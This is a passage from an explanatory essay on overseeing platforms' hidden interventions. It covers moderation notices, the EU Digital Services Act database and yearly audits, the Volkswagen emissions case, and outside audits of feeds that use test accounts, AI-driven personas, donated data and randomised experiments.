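In June 2024 the Court of Appeal in Ghent, Belgium, awarded the politician Tom Vandendriessche substantial damages, which Leerssen puts at €27,279, because Meta had demoted his content. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the judges found that Meta's software had significantly affected him by reducing his reach, but not by deleting several of his posts. They accepted that Meta could demote content automatically to keep its platforms safe, but found that it had failed to provide human review and a way to contest the decision.

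### Whether notices correct mistakes

Many people use their right to object. Users in the EU appealed 165 million content moderation decisions to the platforms themselves in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law, so users could seldom have judged a decision without knowing which rule the platform had applied.

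People mostly appeal when they think the platform was wrong, so the 30% is not an error rate for all decisions. It also reflects platforms' reviews of their own decisions. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Users who took their disputes to these bodies may have had unusually strong cases.

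The Commission's totals also don't show how much the notices contributed, because they combine demotions with removals, which users often discover for themselves. A platform could learn more by comparing the appeal rates for each. If users appeal 5% of removals but almost no demotions, the notices may not be reaching them, or they may care less about demotion. Reviewers could then check a random sample of unappealed demotions to estimate how many were wrong.

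A notice can also be false. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. They used automated accounts, so they knew exactly what each account had done. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. Other reasons were true but uninformative, such as that the video was popular in the user's country.

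The 34% figure may no longer be current, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and go out of date quickly. Still, a wrong explanation can be worse than none. A user who wants fewer videos of some kind might stop commenting on them, which would change nothing if comments were never the reason. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Checkbox* that auditors may also be misled if they use a platform's explanations to judge whether it follows the rules.

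Operators can catch the crudest errors by checking each explanation against the event log before showing it. If the log contains no comments, the explanation should not mention any. To check whether a comment caused a recommendation, engineers would have to rerun the ranking without it and see whether the video still appeared.

### The case for saying less

Some restrictions work because the person doesn't know about them. If a platform hides a spammer's posts without telling them, they may keep posting for weeks. A notice would let them open a new account the same day.

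Notices also help spammers learn what a filter catches. Suppose a message contains 16 phrases and the spammer knows that one of them triggers the filter. He posts half of the phrases from a throwaway account. If he gets a notice, the phrase is in that half, and if not, it is in the other. He then splits the half that contains it and repeats the test, finding the phrase after four posts. With 1,000 phrases he would need only ten. Without notices he would have to guess whether a post had been filtered from the size of its audience, which varies for many other reasons.

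In the Mekić appeal, X made the related argument that bad actors could compare log entries with posts to work out what its software detects, and that a ruling for Mekić would encourage them to request their logs. The scale of spam strengthens this argument. Irion and colleagues cite X's figures for the Netherlands, where it took about 4.53 million actions under its terms between October 2024 and March 2025. Of these, 4.42 million (97%) were automated enforcement against spam and platform manipulation. If X notified everyone, nearly all the notices would go to accounts it suspected of abuse.

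Publishing the criteria for decisions carries a wider risk. In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, the data scientist Eli Talbert argues that people can adapt to a known rule faster than an institution can change it. Once people understood roughly how credit scores and search rankings worked, businesses formed to improve them without making borrowers more reliable or web pages more informative.

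Talbert considers the danger serious when people have a strong incentive to beat the system, can work out how their inputs affect the result, and can exploit a gap between what the system measures and what it is for. The last condition matters most for credit notices. A borrower who learns that her card balances are too high and pays them down improves her score, but she also becomes a safer borrower, which is what the lender wanted.

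### Telling honest users without helping cheats

Not telling users that their account has been restricted often hurts honest users more than spammers. Irion and colleagues note that anyone can check whether an account still appears in search. Professional spammers do this routinely, but Mekić only found out from other people.

EU law also exempts platforms from giving a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content sent in large volumes, which covers much of the spam. In X's Dutch figures, about 116,000 actions in six months fell outside its main spam category, and the argument about spammers is much weaker for most of them. But under the exemption, a platform that mistakes an honest user for a spammer may never tell her. She should at least be able to get an answer on request after proving who she is, which few spammers would want to do.

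Irion and colleagues add that a log like Guano records results but not the logic behind them, and that modern filters are too complex and change too often for outsiders to reconstruct. This is only partly convincing, because the 16-phrase search can be done with results alone and works well against a simple word filter. The district court described the software that caught Mekić as selecting posts by certain words. The argument is stronger for systems that combine many signals with human review.

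Delaying notices would slow such testing. If each notice arrived two weeks late, four rounds would take eight weeks instead of an afternoon. A spammer with 16 accounts could avoid much of the delay by testing every phrase at once. Delayed notice has precedent in US law, which requires notice to people named in a wiretap order, normally within 90 days after the order ends.

For most platform decisions, though, delaying the notice would defeat its purpose. A notice two weeks late would have reached Mekić after X had already lifted the restriction. Article 17 does not generally allow delay either. Delay makes more sense for suspected spam networks or open investigations, provided that the system sends the notice automatically when a fixed period ends, because otherwise it can easily end up never being sent.

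Talbert proposes separating openness to auditors from openness to the people a system judges. Regulators would see the design, training data and outcomes, and qualified researchers could work with the details in secure facilities. The public would not get the detailed criteria, but Talbert argues that people should still know that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and should have a meaningful way to challenge the result.

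This division works only if regulators use what they receive. Talbert accepts that they may lack the capacity to do so, and proposes compulsory reports on unequal results between groups and independent auditors with the power to inspect models. The Dutch authority refused to take up Mekić's complaint, which is a reason to keep individual notices even where a regulator has full access.

A useful notice to Mekić could have been short. X could have told him that its software had matched his post of 11 October to its child-safety policy, that his account would not appear in search during a review, and how to object. Such a notice would not have revealed the word list or the threshold for action.

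The same division can be applied to other interventions:

| Intervention | Tell the person without being asked | Give on request | Reserve for regulators and auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | A dashboard symbol and a monthly count of corrections | The log around a particular incident | Detailed sensor data and old software versions |
| Demotion for breaking a rule | A statement of reasons when it starts | Log entries, with days instead of exact times | Detection rules and thresholds |
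| Demotion by ordinary ranking | The post's audience next to the author's usual audience | The main factors for that post | The ranking model and its test results |
| Order routing | The destination, on the trade confirmation | The best public quote at that moment | The full order trail |
| Personalised pricing | A label and the standard price | The personal data used | The pricing model |

Most of the first column requires little new technology, because the operator can already reach the person through an account, a screen or an email address. The operator has no such way to reach the cyclist beside the car, and operators of AI agents have the same problem with strangers their agents affect.

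## Auditing platforms from their own records

A notice lets one person contest one decision, but finding out whether a platform treats millions of people lawfully requires examining many decisions together. The Digital Services Act provides three ways to do this. Anyone can search a public database of statements of reasons, independent auditors examine each of the largest platforms every year, and researchers can request platform data. All three rely on the platform's own records, so much of the work is checking those records against one another.

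### What the database contains

The European Commission opened the database in September 2023. When a platform owes a user a statement of reasons, it must also file a copy in the database "without undue delay", with personal data removed. In July 2026 the database held about 3 billion entries for the preceding six months, and anyone could download them.

Each entry is a form with fixed fields. The main ones are:

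| Field | What the platform enters |
|---|---|
| Restriction | For example removal, demotion, loss of income from a post, or suspension of an account |
| Ground | The law or the platform's own terms |
| Category | A choice from a fixed list, such as harmful speech or pornography |
| Type of content | For example text, video or synthetic media |
| What prompted the decision | The platform's own initiative, a notice from a user, or a notice from a "trusted flagger", an approved organisation whose reports get priority |
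| Automation | Whether software found the content, and whether software made the decision |
| Dates | When the user posted the content and when the restriction began |
| Optional details | For example a link to the rule that the content broke |

An entry does not identify the post or the user, so the woman with the tenants' notice could not find her case in the database, and an auditor cannot tell whether the decision was right. The database is better for finding patterns, such as a sudden rise in demotions after a software update.

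### Comparing the database with the platforms' reports

The largest platforms must also publish totals of their restrictions every six months. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template, so a computer can compare the totals with the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, using all 630 million statements they filed in the second half of 2025.

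The table shows the restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The two columns should roughly match.

| Platform | Statements in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
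| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube, adverts | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

In its report, YouTube counted about 176 times as many actions against users' content as it entered in the database, yet its two figures for adverts differed by less than 2%. X filed only about 220,000 statements in total, all for illegal content. It labelled nearly all of them as synthetic media and said it had handled them without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. A restriction like the one X imposed on Mekić under its own policy would probably not appear in the database.

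Some of the gap may be lawful, since platforms don't have to issue a statement for much of the spam they remove but may still count it in their reports. An auditor could test this explanation by subtracting spam from the reported totals and comparing again.

Snapchat filed about 1.76 million statements citing users' notices of illegal content, while its report counted 2,961 such actions. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. If the notices they send to users also say that no decision was fully automated, those notices understate how much of the moderation was done by software.

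Platforms also file many statements late. LinkedIn usually filed on the day of the decision, but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. A regulator watching the database for a faulty update at X would typically learn of each wrong restriction about a month later.

The problem predates the common template. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, compared Instagram's reports with the database and suggested three checks: whether the figures within a report add up, whether they match other sources, and whether they change plausibly over time. Instagram's reports failed all three in places. In the first report, the named categories covered only 4.9 million of 76.3 million removals. The second report listed 15.4 million account terminations against 9.0 million in the database, but the fourth listed 18.5 million against 23.7 million. The gap changed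 direction, so Instagram could not have been omitting a constant share of its statements from the database.

A mismatch between two records shows that at least one is incomplete or that they count different things, but not which one is right. A match is weaker evidence than it looks, since two totals drawn from the same faulty log will agree, and the comparison cannot reveal an action missing from both records.

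### An election that left little trace

The database should also help show whether platforms did what they promised. For the European Parliament election of 6–9 June 2024, platforms said in their risk assessments that they had taken special measures, such as closer monitoring, dedicated teams and new automated tools. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these measures in 1.58 billion statements that the same eight platforms filed for March to October 2024.

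They compared the months before the election, the weeks between the election and the July vote on the Commission's president, and the months after that vote. They tracked how many restrictions each platform imposed per day and how long after publication, and they examined the largest spikes separately. Neither the daily number of restrictions nor the delay changed meaningfully around the election.

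The one clear exception was LinkedIn, which restricted a large batch of comments for election misinformation on 11 September. Users had posted most of them in mid-July. The researchers could identify the reason because LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for harm to public debate or elections. When Facebook's restrictions jumped on 29 September, Facebook cited only a broad section of Meta's terms in its statements, so the cause remains unknown.

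The lack of change has at least two possible explanations. Platforms may have done little beyond their usual moderation, or they may have taken preventive measures that restricted nobody and so produced no statements. More detailed entries would help show which is right. Platforms put an average of 42.7% of their statements in a catch-all category, "scope of platform service", in the database's first 100 days, and 41.0% in the last 100 days of the study. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

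A computer could have rejected some errors as soon as they were filed. On 10 May 2024, TikTok reported in more than 12,000 statements that it had restricted posts before their authors published them. These were about 0.1% of that day's total, but an auditor searching for unusually fast decisions would have found almost nothing but these errors.

### What produces no statement

The database's largest gap for overseeing unseen interventions is ordinary ranking. Platforms don't have to file statements about it, so they don't. A platform whose 100 million users each see 100 posts a day makes 10 billion ranking placements daily, more than three times the number of statements the whole database receives in six months.

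Some deliberate demotion is also missing from these records. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that Meta says it demotes "borderline" content, which nearly breaks a rule, but they could not trace this practice in Instagram's statements or reported figures. A platform has a reason to call a demotion a ranking choice rather than rule enforcement, because it then avoids having to send a notice, offer an appeal and submit a database entry.

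A platform could keep a random sample of posts instead of filing a statement for every placement, which would be unreasonable. The sample would include each post's ranking scores and the audience it would have had without a given ranking rule. The Act does not require such a sample, but an auditor with access to the platform's systems could ask for one.

### How the yearly audit works

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They have until the end of December to comply with the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's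 Digital Services Act*.

The platform chooses the auditor and must give it access to data and premises. The rules forbid conflicts of interest and limit how long an auditor can work for the same platform (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The auditor grades each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" and recommends improvements. The platform then publishes a response.

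These audits can check whether platforms meet duties that the database cannot test. For example, platforms must describe the main factors in their ranking. The largest must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling users, and assess the risks that their ranking creates for society.

Solarova and colleagues found that the first audits took their methods from financial auditing. Applied to a setting that is supposed to switch off personalised ranking, those methods would work like this:

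- **Inspection:** the auditor reads the design documents, the code and the configuration of the setting.
- **Observation:** the auditor watches staff test the setting or release a change to it.
- **Inquiry:** the auditor asks the engineers what it does.
- **Confirmation:** the auditor asks someone outside the platform, such as a supplier of user data, whether its records agree.
- **Re-performance:** the auditor uses the setting and checks whether the feed changes as the documents describe.

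Re-performance shows what the software actually did, at least on the day of the test, whereas auditors who rely on inspection and inquiry learn mainly what the platform meant it to do.

Zornetta gives the example of bank auditors, who examine the procedures for detecting suspicious payments rather than every payment. This approach makes sense in finance because a procedure that works will usually keep working unless someone changes it. A ranking system, however, keeps changing because it learns from users' behaviour and because engineers constantly run experiments on it.

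If a faulty update makes the personalisation setting useless for three weeks, an auditor who tests it on one random day of the year has about a 6% chance of noticing. Testing once a month raises the chance to about 69%. If the platform has kept its old software versions and their inputs, the auditor can also replay earlier weeks.

The number of cases matters as much as the number of days. If an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen demotions and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 cases without a mistake. Even a 1% error rate would mean 100,000 wrong demotions out of 10 million. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* quotes Facebook's auditor, EY, on how it tested the confirmations sent to people who report illegal content. EY describes inspecting "a submission", in the singular.

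### Different tests for the same duty

Solarova and colleagues compared four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The auditors used quite different evidence for the same legal duties:

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed ranks posts | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the audit period |
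| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Said the system sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no method or figures | Accepted the age that users had stated; Meta showed no adverts to those under 18 | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
| Use no sensitive data to target adverts | Checked that advertisers could choose only from approved options | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

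TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence, while the auditors of YouTube and Meta gave positive ones on evidence that was no stronger. TikTok's auditor may simply have set a higher standard, so the grades alone do not show that TikTok was the worst of the four. The researchers could read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may describe better tests.

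Auditors also let platforms define what the law requires. According to Holznagel, EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report relied on Meta's definitions of vague terms. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a timely way and to reverse unfounded decisions "without undue delay". Facebook defined both as within 72 hours. An audit on these terms checks whether Facebook meets its own deadline, but not whether that deadline is short enough.

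Holznagel's best example concerns the feed without profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after a user chose it. EY's report did not mention the problem, although an auditor could have found it by closing and reopening the app.

The auditors were most cautious about ranking. In its report on YouTube, EY gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements by KPMG and Deloitte. A positive grade on a duty related to ranking may therefore mean only that the platform published a description and provided a menu.

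### Better grades, and a new auditor for X

Audit opinions improved in the second round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports and finds that the share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%. The share that were positive with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

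The average covers large differences between duties. Negative opinions on the ranking duties fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% a year earlier. But they rose from 15% to 43% for the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to appeal. Nineteen of the 23 reports still had a negative overall conclusion.

The 79% also leaves out duties on which auditors gave no opinion, since the three grades add up to 100%. Leaving these out can make a platform look better without any change in its behaviour. Suppose an auditor grades 100 duties and finds 72 positive, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. If next year's auditor declines to judge five of the 11, the negative share falls from 11% to about 6% and the positive share rises from 72% to about 76%. KPMG's figures do not show how much of the reported improvement came from this, but something similar happened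 at X.

FTI Consulting audited X in the first round. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* reports that FTI was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. X had not properly examined how its recommendations and moderation affected those risks. It claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not produce it.

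FTI also criticised how X had assessed its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which it leaves some posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, while FTI expected it to consider the policy's risks too. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the rules were unclear, that the Commission was already investigating, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI.

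X then hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold judgement in many cases where the Commission is investigating, and the firm gave no conclusions on those duties. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

A change of auditor is not improper in itself, and keeping the same auditor for a long time also risks bias. Auditors can also argue for withholding conclusions during an investigation, since the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no such exception and that FTI reached conclusions during the same investigation. I find his reply convincing. An auditor could state what its own evidence shows and add that the Commission may know more. Under the current practice, an investigation that lasts for years can leave the audit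 without conclusions for just as long.

### The case for the audits

Much of this criticism concerns the first two rounds of a new system. Zornetta notes that financial auditors work with standards developed over decades, while platform auditors began with almost none. Even weak reports have revealed facts outsiders could not have known. For example, Holznagel learned from EY's report that Facebook blocks users who often post illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then for just 24 hours.

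Negative audit opinions may also push platforms to fix problems. The share of negative opinions on the basic duty to send statements of reasons fell from 26% to 5% in a year. Some of the drop may reflect different tests or auditors, but a platform can correct a missing notice much more easily than a biased ranking system.

The reports also go to the Commission, which can use them in enforcement. According to KPMG, the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information by January 2026, and 15 of these had led to investigations. Risk assessment was the most frequent subject, followed by ranking. These figures do not show that an audit prompted any particular case, and Albert notes that the Commission's decisions rest on its own findings. Still, investigators can follow up FTI's criticisms of X, which remain on record even though X replaced the firm.

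### Researchers' access and the fine on X

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and their view counts, which researchers need in bulk. The second lets approved researchers request internal data. Studies of unseen demotion will usually need the second route, because a public view count does not show how many people would have seen the post at a higher rank.

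On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, fining X €120 million. It found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, that its public library of adverts lacked essential information, and that its paid blue tick misled users about who was behind an account. BDO's audit report, published only days earlier, contained no conclusions on these duties because the Commission had been investigating them since 2023.

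Detailed rules on researchers' access to internal data took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a recognised research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. They must explain which data they need, how they will store it, and how the project will help people understand risks to society in the EU. If a national regulator approves the request, the platform either sends the data or lets the researchers work with it in a secure environment.

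The rules also standardise how platforms and regulators handle requests, and they require both to publish information that helps researchers apply. This information could be important because few outsiders would have known to ask X for its Guano log before Mekić's lawsuit revealed it.

There is little evidence so far of how well this works. KPMG found that researchers had made no requests for internal data during the second audit period, which ended before the new rules began. Auditors marked the relevant duties as not applicable for about half of the services. For the rest, they gave mostly positive opinions on procedures that nobody had used. Those opinions show that a platform had a form and a policy, but not whether it would hand over the data.

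*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forms for earlier data requests were hard to find, that the criteria were too strict, and that platforms answered slowly and vaguely. The new rules give researchers a clearer procedure, but they cannot guarantee that a regulator has enough staff to process requests or that a platform's data is complete.

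If access does work, researchers could answer questions that they can't answer from the database alone. Tessa, Amram and colleagues propose obtaining the content that a platform restricted in a given period, together with its internal labels and dates. Researchers would use these to reconstruct the statements the platform should have filed, then compare them with the ones in the database. For YouTube, this could show whether most of the 30 million reported actions required statements that the platform never filed.

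The platform would still extract the data, so researchers need a way to detect omissions. They could publish posts from test accounts beforehand, note which ones the platform restricts, and check whether those posts appear in the data they receive.

### How to judge an audit

The third round of reports appeared in late 2026. They are long and legalistic, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that AI assistants can search for passages with page references. A reader with little time could start with the duties that received no opinion, because a summary of the grades is likely to omit them.

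| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which duties have no opinion? | Few, each with the evidence the auditor did obtain | All those under investigation |
| Who decided what the law requires? | The auditor explains its own standard | The auditor adopts the platform's definitions |
| What did the auditor do? | Ran the software and recorded the results | Read policies and interviewed managers |
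| How many cases did it check? | A random sample, with its size and error rate | One example, or no number |
| Which period do the tests cover? | Repeated tests, or replays of old versions | One visit near the end of the year |
| Do the records agree? | The auditor traced decisions from the internal log to the database and explains any gaps | The auditor checked only that the platform had filed something |
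| Does the audit cover ordinary ranking? | It measures how ranking rules change the audience for posts | It checks only the published description |
| Has anyone used the procedure? | The auditor followed real requests or complaints to the end | The grade rests on a written policy |
| What happened after criticism? | The platform made the change and the next audit tested it | The platform refused and hired another auditor |

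## Testing a system from outside

An audit that starts from a platform's records can miss whatever the platform failed to record. An *outside test* doesn't rely on those records or on any other help from the operator. The tester uses the product as a customer would, or collects data from people who do, and measures the result. In one famous outside test of software, the testers measured the exhaust of a few diesel cars.

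### How Volkswagen passed the official test

US regulators test a new car's emissions in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers, which work like a treadmill, and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected this test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. One sign the software used was the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs.

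The official test could not have exposed this, because it measured the exhaust only under the conditions in which the software cleaned it. Better instruments or more repetitions would have produced the same passing result. Drivers couldn't feel the difference either.

The evidence came from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the engineers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also ran on rollers at the California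 regulator's laboratory, so the engineers could compare the same car in both settings.

On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxide, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit, so a diesel could meet it outside the laboratory.

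Some excess over the laboratory level would have been normal, because roads have hills, traffic and hard acceleration. Daniel Carder, one of the engineers, later said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that emissions 3 to 4 times that level would not be surprising, but the Volkswagens emitted well over that.

The road tests showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports. Outside tests often find a difference that only someone with access to the software can explain.

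### Test accounts

A platform's feed is harder to test than a car's exhaust, which has a legal limit. The platform shows every user something different, and no law sets how many people should see a post. Publishing the code doesn't solve this. X has released the source code of its recommendation system, but outsiders cannot verify it without the trained model and the live data (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*).

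Testers usually create accounts, called sock puppets, that stand in for users. They give each account a history by following certain people or watching certain videos, log in on a schedule, and save what the platform shows. They then compare accounts that differ in only one respect. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used a script that logged in to each Twitter account twice a day, at random times in the morning and evening, around the 2022 US midterm elections. The script saved the first 50 posts from the ranked feed and, as a baseline, the first 50 from the chronological feed.

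The same approach can compare how a system treats different political sides. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) reports 323 such experiments. Accounts that began by watching Republican videos got about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts that began with Democratic videos.

Scripts are cheap to run but behave unlike people, and their results soon go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated earlier audits in 2025, a task that took about nine person-months. It found that watching a video for longer influenced the feed most, whereas the original studies had found that following a creator did. When two accounts did exactly the same things at the same time, their videos' hashtags overlapped by only 10% on average, compared with 35% about three years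 before. A tester who compared one "young" account with one "old" account would therefore find large differences even if TikTok ignored age. The tester also needs pairs of identical accounts to see how much feeds differ by chance.

Morosini and colleagues replaced the script with an AI model. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. It did so in the role of one of 14 invented characters, which the researchers based on census data and a survey of political views. Each account browsed both of X's feeds:

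| Type of post | Share of the chronological feed | Share of the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% (within the margin of error) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. For left-leaning characters, toxic posts were 80% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but for right-leaning characters there was no clear difference. The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the table shows the full effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of the order.

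The AI accounts also allowed a test that is nearly impossible with real people, because a 60-year-old and a 25-year-old differ in behaviour as well as in the birth dates on their accounts. The 80 accounts for each character followed the same instructions, and the researchers changed only the age, gender or location that X could see. On average, the changes made no clear difference. But of 252 comparisons for individual characters, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the effects went in different directions. An audit that reports only averages could miss unequal treatment of this kind. However, 20 accounts for each version are too few to identify reliably which groups X treated differently.

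### Histories from real users

In *data donation*, users download the history a platform holds on them and give researchers a copy. The researchers look up the posts or videos and search for patterns. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a TikTok study that collected data from 347 users this way. Other researchers later analysed that dataset and estimated that TikTok had personalised 30% to 50% of the videos.

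Volunteers may differ from other users, and their histories contain only what the platform showed them, so researchers cannot tell what it left out. To learn whether the platform demoted the notice of the tenants' meeting, they would need data from the woman's followers, because her own history would not show who had seen it.

Posts also disappear. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares what test accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research interfaces returned weeks or months later. By then, deletions, moderation and changes to account settings had made some content unavailable. Testers should therefore save each post when they first see it.

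### Experiments on X's feed

To find out how a feed affects its readers, researchers have to change it for some people at random and compare them with others, because test accounts and donated histories don't show those effects. One way to change the feed is to ask volunteers to install a browser extension. The extension intercepts the feed before it reaches the screen and sends it to the researchers' server, which scores the posts and returns them in a new order.

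*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 US users of X who installed a browser extension. After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile political posts down some people's feeds for a week and added more of them to other people's. Compared with people whose feeds were left alone, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these shifts with three years or more of change in US attitudes.

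Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. That figure includes the people whose feeds were unchanged, but it fits earlier evidence that readers seldom notice ranking, even when they have installed the software that does it.

The extension worked only in a desktop browser and added about three seconds when the feed first opened. Because it couldn't access all of X's posts, it took extra ones from other participants' feeds. More importantly, it tested a ranking the researchers had designed, so the results don't show what X's own ranking does.

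Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's ranking using a setting open to every user. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned US users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made opinions on current issues more conservative. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Party loyalty did not change. Among people who had started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

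One likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the study, so they may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Either way, if an operator switches a system off and sees no change, the system may still have had a lasting effect. The operator should also test what happens when people first encounter the system.

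Some participants ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in both feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common. The 20% figure is close to the 23% that Morosini and colleagues measured for right-leaning posts more than a year later. The two studies have different weaknesses because one used real people and the other used invented ones, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

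This kind of experiment depends on the platform offering a suitable setting and on people sticking to it. Of the people Gauthier and colleagues could check, 89% had stuck to it.

### Two trials with Nextdoor's help

A platform can run a much larger experiment, because it can change people's feeds without asking them to install anything and already records what they do. This is not strictly an outside test, but it gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analyses two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In each trial, Nextdoor hid offensive content from half of the 100,000 members involved.

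In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid comments only after a member had reported them and a model had scored them as likely to be removed by moderators. Many people had read the comments by then, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as someone published them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

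Neither trial found a significant change in how often members visited, how much they read or wrote, or how often they wrote something offensive. In the second trial, the comments members read became very slightly less toxic.

The second trial was a weaker test than the 95% makes it look, because there was little to hide. In the unfiltered group, offensive posts accounted for only about one post view in 1,750, and offensive comments for about one comment view in 410, so removing nearly all the offensive posts barely changed what an average member read. The researchers also looked separately at members who had seen offensive content before the trial, and found no clear change in their behaviour either.

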